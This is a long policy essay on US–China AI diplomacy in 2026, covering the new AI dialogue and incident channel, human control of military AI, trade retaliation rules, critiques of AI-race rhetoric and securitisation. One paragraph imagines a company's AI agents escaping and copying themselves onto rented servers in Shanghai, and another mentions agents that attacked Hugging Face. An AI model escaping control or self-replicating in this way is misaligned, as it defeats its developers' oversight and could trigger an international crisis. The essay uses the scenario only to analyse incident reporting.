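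Some evidence suggests that Washington would benefit from such a review. After Shenzhen, Bessent had to play down differences he had voiced between the Treasury Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. This fits Triolo and Qian's complaint about fragmented government. But the disagreement seems to have been about policy, and a technical review can't settle how much risk the United States should take to sell more chips.

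### The dialogue on "super intelligence"

The AI dialogue dates from the Beijing meeting. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the White House's May fact sheet does not mention AI.

The first session took place in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Officials held it during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. The US commission of 2021 had wanted to keep talks on escalation separate, so that a trade dispute could not interrupt them.

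The leaders then made the dialogue official. The White House called it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and reported that both sides had agreed to use the new term. It appears in the Chinese list as the AI Dialogue. The two accounts also differ slightly on the timing of the next session, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and China expected in November.

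It is unclear whether the dialogue met that deadline. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua and Reuters reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither mentioned a separate session of experts. The governments might count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but the two presidents are unlikely to have compared testing methods in detail.

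Some former American officials argue that such talks are useful even without an agreement, because they give Washington insight into China's progress in AI, its risks and its vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could put off officials in Beijing. Chinese officials who expect the Americans to look for weaknesses will tell them less. The same problem makes arms inspections hard to agree on.

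### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel has the clearest purpose of the new mechanisms, but the governments have published almost no details about it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported that public statements had also not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

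These details would matter in an emergency. Suppose engineers at an American company discover that some of its AI agents have escaped and are running on rented servers in Shanghai. They would first have to tell the US government so that it could warn China. Officials would then have to decide whether the escape threatened national security. If the agents had only copied themselves, an American official might decide it didn't, while a Chinese official who found unknown American software on the servers might suspect an attack.

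The American government would also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning would reveal that a leading company had lost control of its system, and perhaps how. It might also help Chinese engineers capture a copy of the agents. But if China discovered the agents first, persuading Beijing that nobody had sent them would be much harder. Early warnings would be easier to send if the threshold for alerts were low and sending one did not imply fault. The two navies had an advantage because they wrote down which manoeuvres were forbidden before they began discussing complaints.

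Separately, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could be as important as the AI channel, since a commander who sees a strange cyberattack may call another commander before anyone at the Treasury hears about it. It would help if both channels passed on the same information.

### Humans in military decisions

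The main result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding about military use. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called the understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent describes it, goes much further. It could prevent an automated system from turning a false warning into an attack, as might have happened in 1983 without Petrov. In Schelling's model it would lower *P*, the chance of a mistaken attack, and it is also a mild form of technological restraint.

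But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military decisions. It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi may have agreed to more in private, but China has not publicly committed itself to the understanding as Bessent described it.

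Bessent's own wording also leaves room for disagreement. A rule for *any* military decision would cover a ship's missile defences, which may have only seconds to respond, while a rule for *major* actions might not. A human could be "involved" either by studying the evidence for ten minutes before approving a strike or by watching a screen with the power to cancel one. If a system recommends 60 targets an hour, an officer who must approve each one has about a minute per target and may approve them with little review.

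Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a system that asks for human approval in peacetime could probably run without it in war after a software change. The promise is still worth having because it gives officers in both countries a reason to object if a superior wants to remove human control, and it gives the dialogue something specific to define. But neither government can safely assume that the other will keep it.

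### Two ideas of stability

Since May both governments have promised to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they mean different things by it. Beijing's definition includes keeping competition within "proper limits" as well as reducing risk and staying in contact, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Most nuclear strategists define stability more narrowly. Under Beijing's definition, a strict new chip control could be a breach of stability, while American officials can see the same control as ordinary competition, which their promise was never meant to limit.

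The leaders also want different things from AI diplomacy. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration rejects global rules that could constrain AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supported the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Because it is hosting the G20 summit in Miami, the summit is unlikely to produce common rules.

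China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked Guo in September whether a two-country dialogue meant this position had changed, he said China would pursue both, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

The two countries' positions still overlap somewhat. In Shenzhen, Trump called for more cooperation on superintelligence, and Xi called for more coordination on safety. A modest exchange of warnings and testing methods would fit both positions, but a joint waiting period or a limit on training would not fit Trump's, at least for now. Xi's words are not good evidence that he would agree to slow down either, because China might accept talk of human control more readily than limits on its own laboratories, especially while it is trying to catch up.

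### What each side did in the meantime

Both governments tightened their controls while setting up the new channels. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

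A published draft gives foreign companies time to object and adjust, the kind of predictability Triolo and Qian want. But exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance even before the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If China keeps the exemption for open technology, the controls will do little to slow the spread of the models it already publishes. The controls could have a larger effect if Chinese companies start releasing fewer models openly.

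On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Renting had let a Chinese laboratory train a model on chips it could not legally import, so the new limits close a large gap in the older rules.

Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. Bessent said there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own chips, which were probably many years behind. If he is right, more generous licences for the H200 would not immediately restore American sales, and the case for easing controls to win back customers is weaker than it was a few years ago.

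The US government also has an AI supply-chain pact with nine allies. The pact could help its members withstand a Chinese embargo. That would make a sudden cut-off less frightening, but it would also weaken the mutual deterrence behind the truce with China.

These measures slow the spread of technology, and the chip limits are also meant to slow China's progress at the frontier. None of them came from the new boards or the dialogue, and the boards had no authority to prevent them.

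The American chip controls of November 2026 have so far caused less open friction than those of December 2024. China answered the earlier controls within a day by banning some mineral exports. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the later ones, and Xinhua's account of it does not mention chips. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The new channels may have helped, but Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week and had reason to avoid a public quarrel, and China may yet respond.

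### Do the boards need a circuit breaker?

In May 2026 an article in The Diplomat criticised the new boards for lacking rules to handle disputes, and argued for a "circuit breaker". On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker temporarily halts trading when prices fall too fast. A trade version might require a government to wait and hold talks before answering a new control with one of its own.

A promise by the US and China to wait 30 days before retaliating could have limited the escalation of 2025. The US government introduced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, so China would have had to wait until 29 October to retaliate, the day before Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China might not have widened its rare-earth controls, and Trump might not have threatened an extra 100% tariff.

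But the Affiliates Rule would still have applied to China for those 30 days, so a pause that applies only to retaliation rewards whoever acts first. Suspending the original measure as well would be fairer. American officials would object that China could then delay any control by disputing it, and that Chinese companies would use the month to stockpile. An exception for urgent security threats would answer this objection, but both governments already describe most of their controls as security measures, so the rule might never apply to the disputes that matter.

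A circuit breaker would be far easier to verify than a rule on AI testing, because governments usually publish their export controls. Each side would know if the other had broken its promise, and neither would have to let inspectors into a laboratory. In a repeated game, being able to detect violations makes cooperation much easier to sustain. A government could still cheat quietly, for example by slowing licences or customs checks, but probably not on the scale of October 2025.

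The usual reply is that regular contact has to come first. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought it important because it set up working groups that could help keep disputes from escalating. Officials who already know each other may be able to settle a small dispute over the phone, and after a year of working together they may write better rules than they could at a summit. If they adopted a strict rule too early and one side broke it, the boards could immediately lose credibility.

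This is a fair defence of the boards in their first months, but it becomes less convincing with time. American and Chinese trade officials were in regular contact from 1983 to 2017, and the trade war began the following year. That contact did not lead to rules on retaliation, and there is no obvious reason contact would do so now unless someone puts such rules on the agenda. The two governments could start with a small promise, such as 14 days' notice before retaliating over civilian goods, and extend it if both kept it.

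### What a few months can show

The boards had been working for only about ten weeks by early December. Suppose the United States and China have one serious technology crisis a year on average, and that crises arrive at random. The chance of a quiet ten weeks is then

*e*^(−10/52) ≈ 83%,

even if the boards do nothing. If they halve the rate of crises, the chance rises to 91%. Someone who began with even odds that the boards halve the risk should therefore raise the estimate only to about 52% after a quiet autumn. It would take three years without a crisis before so much calm had less than a 5% chance of happening with useless boards.

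Even a long calm could have causes other than the mechanisms. Both countries learned in 2025 how much the other could hurt them. Trump and Xi have also been meeting unusually often, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the relationship in May as anchored by the two presidents. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also announced agreements with Russia's President Putin on energy and nuclear risks. A standing body is supposed to keep working when leaders stop getting along, but nobody has been able to test that yet.

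The mechanisms' effect on the pace of AI is easier to judge, because they have included almost nothing that could change it. The boards do not deal with AI, and the announced dialogue and incident channel do not require any company to test a model, delay it or stop training. Anthropic's six-week delay was the company's own decision. So far the mechanisms support the modest claim that governments can talk about AI without slowing it, but not the claim that such talks can remove the dangers of a race.

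Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters, a more reliable source, treated this as undecided. China's suspension of its wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027. If the suspension lapses and officials on the new boards still prevent another round of retaliation, that will be better evidence for the boards than anything that happened in the autumn.

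## Does such a body make rivalry look normal?

A board that prevented the next round of retaliation could still do harm if it led officials to treat the rivalry as permanent. Three groups of critics have raised related objections. American critics of great-power competition think an institution built around rivalry makes a policy choice look unavoidable. Chinese officials have suspected that safety rules would let Washington push harder. Hawks in Washington think managing the rivalry helps Beijing and makes Americans complacent. Most of these critics wrote before anyone had proposed a technology board, so their arguments need some adapting.

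### A choice presented as a fact

The first group could object to Triolo and Qian calling competition "inevitable—and welcome" and writing that the board's purpose is "not to reduce competition".

In *Against Great Power Competition*, a February 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, the political scientist Daniel Nexon had already disputed the word "inevitable". He accepts that great powers always compete, and that competition "never really went away" even in the 1990s. But he argues that its intensity depends on governments' choices, sometimes on small tactical decisions that nobody intended as a strategy. He also thinks competition is only a means, so a government should compete over something specific, and only where competing works better than cooperating. Otherwise, he warns, people can use "great-power competition" to justify almost anything.

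A board that covers technology competition in general would have this problem. For example, American and Chinese health agencies might share data on new pathogens. If the board took over biosecurity, as Triolo and Qian propose, that exchange would appear on the same agenda as chip thresholds, and an official might ask for the first time what the United States was getting in return.

Nexon objects to making competition the purpose, not to the tools a board would use. In *An "Era of Great-Power Competition" is Not a Thing* (2021), a blog post about his article, he credits Reagan and Gorbachev with realising by 1987 that confidence-building measures and cooperation may be the best response to growing competition. Most of his criticism would not apply to a body set up to prevent AI incidents, even if the same officials ran it.

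Triolo and Qian may have chosen the language of competition because it is more acceptable in Washington. They assure readers that dialogue is not "a concession" and should not be "confused with cooperation". *The rhetorical trap of great power competition* (2021) describes how policymakers use such language to make diplomacy or military withdrawal sound tough. They can present leaving the Middle East, for instance, as a way to free resources for competing with China. But hawks can reply that China is expanding in the Middle East, so the United States must stay there to compete. If a board is promoted as a better way to compete, opponents could similarly argue that leaving it would be an even better way.

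In *The Rivalry Peril*, Jackson and Brenes (2025) argue more broadly that long competition with China worsens inequality, encourages xenophobia and makes violence more likely. They see the rivalry as partly a domestic project. According to the Sinica Podcast, which interviewed them, they argue that it reshapes budgets and coalitions and makes dissent suspect. On this view, a permanent board would give the project a staff and a budget.

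One of their examples is the China Initiative, the Justice Department campaign that frightened many scientists away from Chinese partners. It is good evidence that hostility does damage at home, but poor evidence against a board, because the rivalry grew without an institution to manage it. The department launched the campaign in November 2018, after the regular economic dialogues between the two countries had lapsed.

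### Cover for an arms race

Alva Myrdal's criticism applies more directly to a body that rivals share. Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks for more than a decade. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she charged that the superpowers used arms control as cover for the arms race, by making proposals they knew the other side would reject and agreeing mostly to limits that did not affect their important programmes.

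The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how this could happen. After years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and eventually carried out more than they had before the treaty. Much of the public pressure disappeared with the fallout. SALT I, which capped missile launchers but not the warheads on them, also fits Myrdal's account.

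Defenders usually argue that a partial agreement is better than none. The treaty kept a great deal of radioactive material out of the air, and without it the protests might have faded before producing a complete ban. It is also hard to tell a sham negotiation from a sincere one that failed.

An AI dialogue could relieve public pressure in the same way. An incident channel requires very little from the two governments and lets them say that they are dealing with the danger. If members of Congress then dropped a testing bill on the grounds that the dialogue was already addressing the problem, Myrdal's charge would apply. That does not seem to have happened yet. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals for limits two months after the governments agreed to set up the channel, so the pressure has not gone away.

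### Can talk of a race start one?

Some writers think the problem is the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and a real race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They conceded that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as China's announced aim of global leadership in AI.

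In the first version of the testing game, each state tests its AI system only if it thinks the other probably will. Speeches about an all-out race could by themselves make both states doubt that and rush, even though neither wanted to. In the second version, each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so the speeches make no difference. Such speeches can therefore start a race only where reassurance could have prevented one, so anyone who expects a board to help by reassuring governments should also worry about how its founders describe it.

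By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was making the stronger claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He and other critics offer two main kinds of evidence.

One concern is that companies benefit from talk of rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes a campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The campaign's website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned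 China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted.

This shows that the story is useful to AI companies, but a company can also profit from a warning that is true. Officials have also used the story to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while officials under Trump have used it to argue for fewer rules and for selling more American technology abroad. That fits Nexon's complaint that competition can justify almost anything, and suggests that people often use race talk to justify what they already wanted to do.

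The other kind of evidence is China's own plans. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said there was some interest in AGI but that it was not driving Party policy.

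This evidence has limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer its aims from public statements and revised rules. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Xi has also urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. This is plainly a call to compete, though not to race to superintelligence.

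Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that a US government determined to win would be unlikely to sell H200 chips to China. They fear that talk of a race could still provoke China into racing. China's proposal in October to control exports of 23 AI technologies is a small step towards racing, but it followed four years of American chip controls, which are a more likely cause than American talk of a race.

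There is little direct evidence that race talk changes minds. In a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different short messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect on their preferences, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Years of repetition by politicians may have more effect than one short text. Even so, race talk has not persuaded everyone. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

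The effect on Chinese advocates of safety may matter more. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the new American AI plan, which declared a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how race talk could become self-fulfilling, by weakening the people on the other side who argue for caution.

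Triolo partly agrees with the critics, and Rendall and colleagues cite his 2025 essay to support their view that China is not obviously racing. A board could even correct the impression that China is racing, if American and Chinese engineers met often enough to learn what the other country was building. This would be easier if the board's founding document did not begin by declaring competition inevitable.

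### Beijing's objection to guardrails

Under President Biden, American officials wanted guardrails so that the United States and China could compete hard without fighting. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, rejected the idea in March 2023. *US actions push 'guardrails' off track* (Zhao, 2023) quotes him as saying guardrails meant that "China should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". Qin added that if the United States did not slow down, no amount of guardrails could prevent a crash.

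Chinese officials also feared that guardrails would legitimise American behaviour they considered provocative, according to a 2023 commentary from the Asia Society. Beijing wanted American ships to leave the South China Sea, for example, and did not want better rules for encounters with them.

This rests on an argument about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when something else limits the damage. The Diplomat's *Why Beijing Isn't Interested in Setting Guardrails for China-US Competition* explains that, from Beijing's point of view, guardrails would let Washington add sanctions while avoiding conflict, whereas without them the Americans would have to be careful.

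Moral hazard is a problem only where fear of a clash is what holds a government back. Suppose Washington is considering a measure that would bring it 10 units of benefit, and a clash with China would do it 100 units of harm. If the measure carries a 12% risk of a clash, the expected harm is 12, so Washington holds back. A hotline that cuts the risk to 6% also cuts the expected harm to 6, so Washington goes ahead. China then suffers the measure, and the risk of a clash rises from zero to 6%. But if the measure were worth 15 units, Washington would go ahead even without the hotline, which would then halve the risk.

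The events of 2023 suggest that this fear was not holding Washington back on chips. China cut off high-level military contact after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that February. In October, with contact still suspended, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. This is a single case, and American officials might have gone further if the channels had been open, but tightening the controls was the opposite of the caution the argument predicts.

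China's control of minerals does seem to make Washington hesitate. An AI incident channel would not weaken that threat, so it should create little moral hazard. Triolo and Qian's long mineral licences are riskier in this respect. If American factories could count on five years of rare earths, Washington could tighten chip controls with less fear of losing supplies. Beijing would probably want the right to cancel the licences in response, which would make them much less useful to the factories.

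### Chinese scholars in 2026

Some Chinese scholars now accept a premise that Qin resisted, that competition has to be acknowledged. In *Shared safety responsibility* (China Daily, 2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls acknowledging competition "the necessary starting point" for serious cooperation on AI. Cai wants risk alerts, incident reports, crisis communication and limits on the most dangerous uses.

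Cai's conditions retain much of the old objection. Cai says the two countries should compare testing methods, but neither should write the standards and inspect the other. Safety tests should not become an excuse to examine a company's model weights or training data, and governments should not use AI security to justify restricting civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. In 2023, Ted Galen Carpenter of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, similarly told Zhao that guardrails could be useful only if they were clear and both countries had an equal say in them. He said Washington too often wrote its own and expected China to comply.

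China's official position has also changed. Xi's formula of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" includes managed competition, according to BISI. One likely reason for the change is that China has gained leverage. In 2023 guardrails looked like protection for the side applying pressure, but since 2025 China has shown that it can apply pressure of its own, and it now has something to gain from rules that bind both sides.

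Not everyone in China has accepted the language of competition. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, argues that the "race" narrative prioritises speed and makes sharing information politically sensitive. An article in a state newspaper is also weak evidence of what China's leaders think. But Cai's conditions are specific enough to use in designing a board, and the condition on model weights would rule out the most thorough kind of inspection.

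### The hawkish objection

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, think the United States should win its competition with China rather than manage it. *No Substitute for Victory*, their 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, warned that Biden's policy risked putting "processes over outcomes". *The high cost of failing to contain China*, a shorter version published in the Washington Post that year, compares the policy to détente, the period of calmer relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They believe détente failed, and that repeating it makes Americans complacent and "signals weakness to Beijing".

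This stems from a disagreement about how China's leaders react to pressure. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, suggested that more pressure would make Beijing more aggressive. If so, the policy Pottinger and Gallagher favor would feed the security dilemma. In *What Does America Want from China?*, they reply that communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. If they are right, a board that succeeded in making Beijing feel safer would be dangerous because it would also make Beijing more aggressive.

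Their main evidence is that Soviet aggression grew during détente and declined after the United States became more confrontational around 1980. But that is one case, and the Soviet Union had economic troubles and a new leader by the time relations improved. Nexon draws the opposite lesson from Reagan, who ended up negotiating with Gorbachev. Under Reagan, the US Navy also kept attending the yearly meetings on incidents at sea while it expanded its fleet, so a narrow safety channel evidently did not make the Americans complacent.

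Hawks can also object that a seat on a shared board would legitimise the Chinese government. This is not very persuasive, because Washington negotiated with Moscow for decades without approving of it. There is evidence for their other objection, that a board would turn security controls into bargaining chips. In the truce of October 2025, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which it had presented as a security measure, while China suspended its new mineral controls. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington also eased controls on some AI chips, including the H200. ICAS reports that when shipments of rare-earth magnets fell short in early 2026, senior American officials were reluctant to complain publicly in case they upset the trade truce.

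None of this required a technology board, so a board cannot be the cause. But a board could make such trades routine, especially if the Treasury Secretary ran talks on both chips and minerals, as Triolo and Qian suggest. Supporters of a combined board hope for the same routine trades that hawks fear. The Board of Trade avoids this problem because it handles only "non-sensitive goods". A technology board could copy that separation, though it would then have less to offer Beijing. Each government would set its own security thresholds, and the shared meetings would cover only advance notice and incidents.

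FDD's *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026), by Craig Singleton, takes a more moderate line on the Beijing summit. Singleton thinks both countries need time, China to work around American technology controls and the United States to reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies. A pause therefore helps whichever country uses it better. He observes that the 2025 truce moved the pressure elsewhere. Washington approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, and Beijing ordered Chinese refiners not to comply with American sanctions. This resembles Beijing's old argument about moral hazard, except that both governments used the calm to push harder.

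### How to tell whether a body deepens rivalry

Defenders of a board can reply to all these critics that the rivalry exists with or without one. The chip controls of 2022 and the escalation of 2025 both came before the new boards. Nexon concedes that some of the competition is real, and so do Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But this reply answers only the claim that a board would create the rivalry. A board could still make an existing rivalry wider, more intense or harder to end.

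Comparing years with and without a board would not show whether the board makes rivalry look normal. Governments set up such bodies when relations are bad, so a board could look harmful even if it helped. More specific signs would be better evidence.

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **It spreads rivalry to new subjects** | Cooperation falls faster in fields the board covers than in similar fields it does not | Cooperation follows the same trend in both |
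| **It gives cover to a race** | Legislators cite the board as a reason to drop stricter rules | Pressure for stricter rules continues, and some pass |
| **It creates moral hazard** | Officials approve measures they had rejected as too dangerous, because a channel now exists | New controls come no faster, and follow the same triggers as before |
| **It turns controls into bargaining chips** | Controls loosen when minerals flow, with no new technical findings | Changes follow technical reviews, even when talks go badly |

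Researchers could test the first charge with a method economists have used to study export controls. Suppose a board takes over biosecurity but not climate science. If joint American and Chinese papers then fall by 10% in biosecurity and 4% in climate science, the board may be responsible for the additional 6-percentage-point drop in biosecurity. This comparison works only if the two fields were on similar paths beforehand and the board did not choose biosecurity because cooperation there was already weakening.

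Moral hazard would be the hardest to detect, because the best evidence would be in confidential records of why officials approved a measure. Looser controls are easier to see, and by that test officials had already begun trading security measures in 2025. A board would have to show that it had made such trades rarer.

A survey experiment could test the effect on public opinion before anyone sets up a board. Researchers could tell one group of Americans about a permanent board to manage technology competition with China, a second group about a body to prevent AI accidents, and a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups how likely a lasting conflict is. If only the first group became more pessimistic, the harm would come from the board's name, not its meetings. The same experiment in China would be at least as useful, though harder to run.

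Governments could also make a board less permanent. Triolo and Qian want a standing institution because AI can change within months, too fast for policy reviews held every few years. But the board's charter could expire after five years unless both governments renewed it and named the disputes it still had to deal with. Officials would then have to answer Nexon's question about what they were competing over, and why, at each renewal.

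## Does such a body strengthen the security state?

Some critics worry more about a technology board's effect on power within each country than on relations between rivals. They fear it would strengthen the security state, meaning the agencies, secrecy rules, emergency powers and contractors through which a government pursues national security. Even if a board made war less likely, it could leave a few officials and companies with lasting power over research. Almost all the evidence comes from the United States, because China publishes much less about how its security agencies work.

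### How an issue becomes a security matter

The best-known account of this process is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security*. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, leaders can take emergency measures that people would normally reject. E-International Relations explains that using the word "security" is not enough without the audience's agreement. The theory's founders generally saw securitisation as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) adds that the response may be excessive and escape legal and political control.

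The theory does not show whether a threat is real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did real damage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that advanced AI deserves some security attention, but it objects that a small group is deciding who may use the models, and when, on terms that outsiders can't see.

Later scholars pointed out that an issue can also become a security matter through routine, as officials add it to their forms, databases and vetting procedures. A technology board would probably work this way, since it would mostly conduct reviews and hold meetings.

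Suppose a university laboratory uses AI to predict which mutations would help a flu virus spread. At first this is a matter for the university and a health agency. Triolo and Qian would bring the expertise of the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and the national laboratories into a single strategic process. They want to close the gap between technical experts and national-security officials, but critics say the separation protects civilian science. The laboratory's work would now come before a board that deals with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

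Such a body would probably lead to more secrecy. Officials would want to test whether a laboratory's model could help someone make a weapon, and they would classify the test because its details might serve as instructions. That is reasonable, but the laboratory's researchers could not then challenge a test they were not allowed to read.

The officials would still need outside advice, and they could take it only from people with security clearances. Many of those people work for companies with security contracts. Even honest advisers may believe that the country needs more of what their companies sell.

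By this time the review would have its own staff and budget. Officials would be blamed if they ended it and something went wrong, but they would rarely hear about the research that a useless review had prevented. The wartime patent officials who left secrecy orders in place behaved similarly.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how one restriction leads to another. An official may first ask whether people can remove an open model's safeguards. The official then asks whether a rival could copy a closed model by studying its answers, then whether a paying customer will get round its safeguards, and then whether thieves could steal it from a private data centre. Leicht thinks all these questions are fair. The process is therefore hard to stop, because it can continue without anyone acting in bad faith.

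### The National Security Council

One of Triolo and Qian's precedents is the US National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president on combining domestic, foreign and military policy. A small staff under an executive secretary organised its papers and meetings. President Truman stayed away from most of the early meetings, partly to make clear that the council only gave advice.

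The National Security Council gained most of its power after 1947, without new laws. In 1953, President Eisenhower appointed the first national security adviser. The National Security Act of 1947 had not created that post, and its holder does not need Senate confirmation. Under President Nixon, Henry Kissinger used the post to conduct secret diplomacy with Beijing and Moscow. In the mid-1980s, members of the council's staff helped arrange secret arms sales to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had cut off military aid to them.

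The National Security Council staff grew to about 400 under President Obama, including technical and support workers. That growth was reversible, since Congress capped policy staff at 200 in 2016 and President Trump cut the staff sharply in 2025. The shift of power towards the White House has lasted longer, and presidents of both parties have kept the post of national security adviser.

The Cold War would have enlarged the security state even without the National Security Council, and the 1947 act that created the council also created the Central Intelligence Agency. But the council shows that a body with no authority over departments can become powerful if the president prefers to work through it. Triolo and Qian want to "integrate expertise without centralizing bureaucracy", which is close to what Congress intended in 1947. The permanent technical head they propose would be independent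 of every department, much like the national security adviser. They do not say whether the Senate would confirm the head.

### The commission that met in secret

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed the Technology Competitiveness Council, is a closer test because it dealt with AI. Congress set it up in 2018. In its first year it held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that campaigns for privacy. None of the meetings was open to the public. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither.

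The government replied that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019, because Congress had established the commission in the executive branch and the act covers such bodies. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) reports his view that the government was inviting him not to read the law literally.

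The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, which must announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers. McFadden, of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, disagreed again in June 2020 (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Levine (2020) noted in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the rulings came early enough to affect the commission's final year. The commission held public meetings before approving its final report in March 2021, and EPIC settled the case that July (EPIC, 2021).

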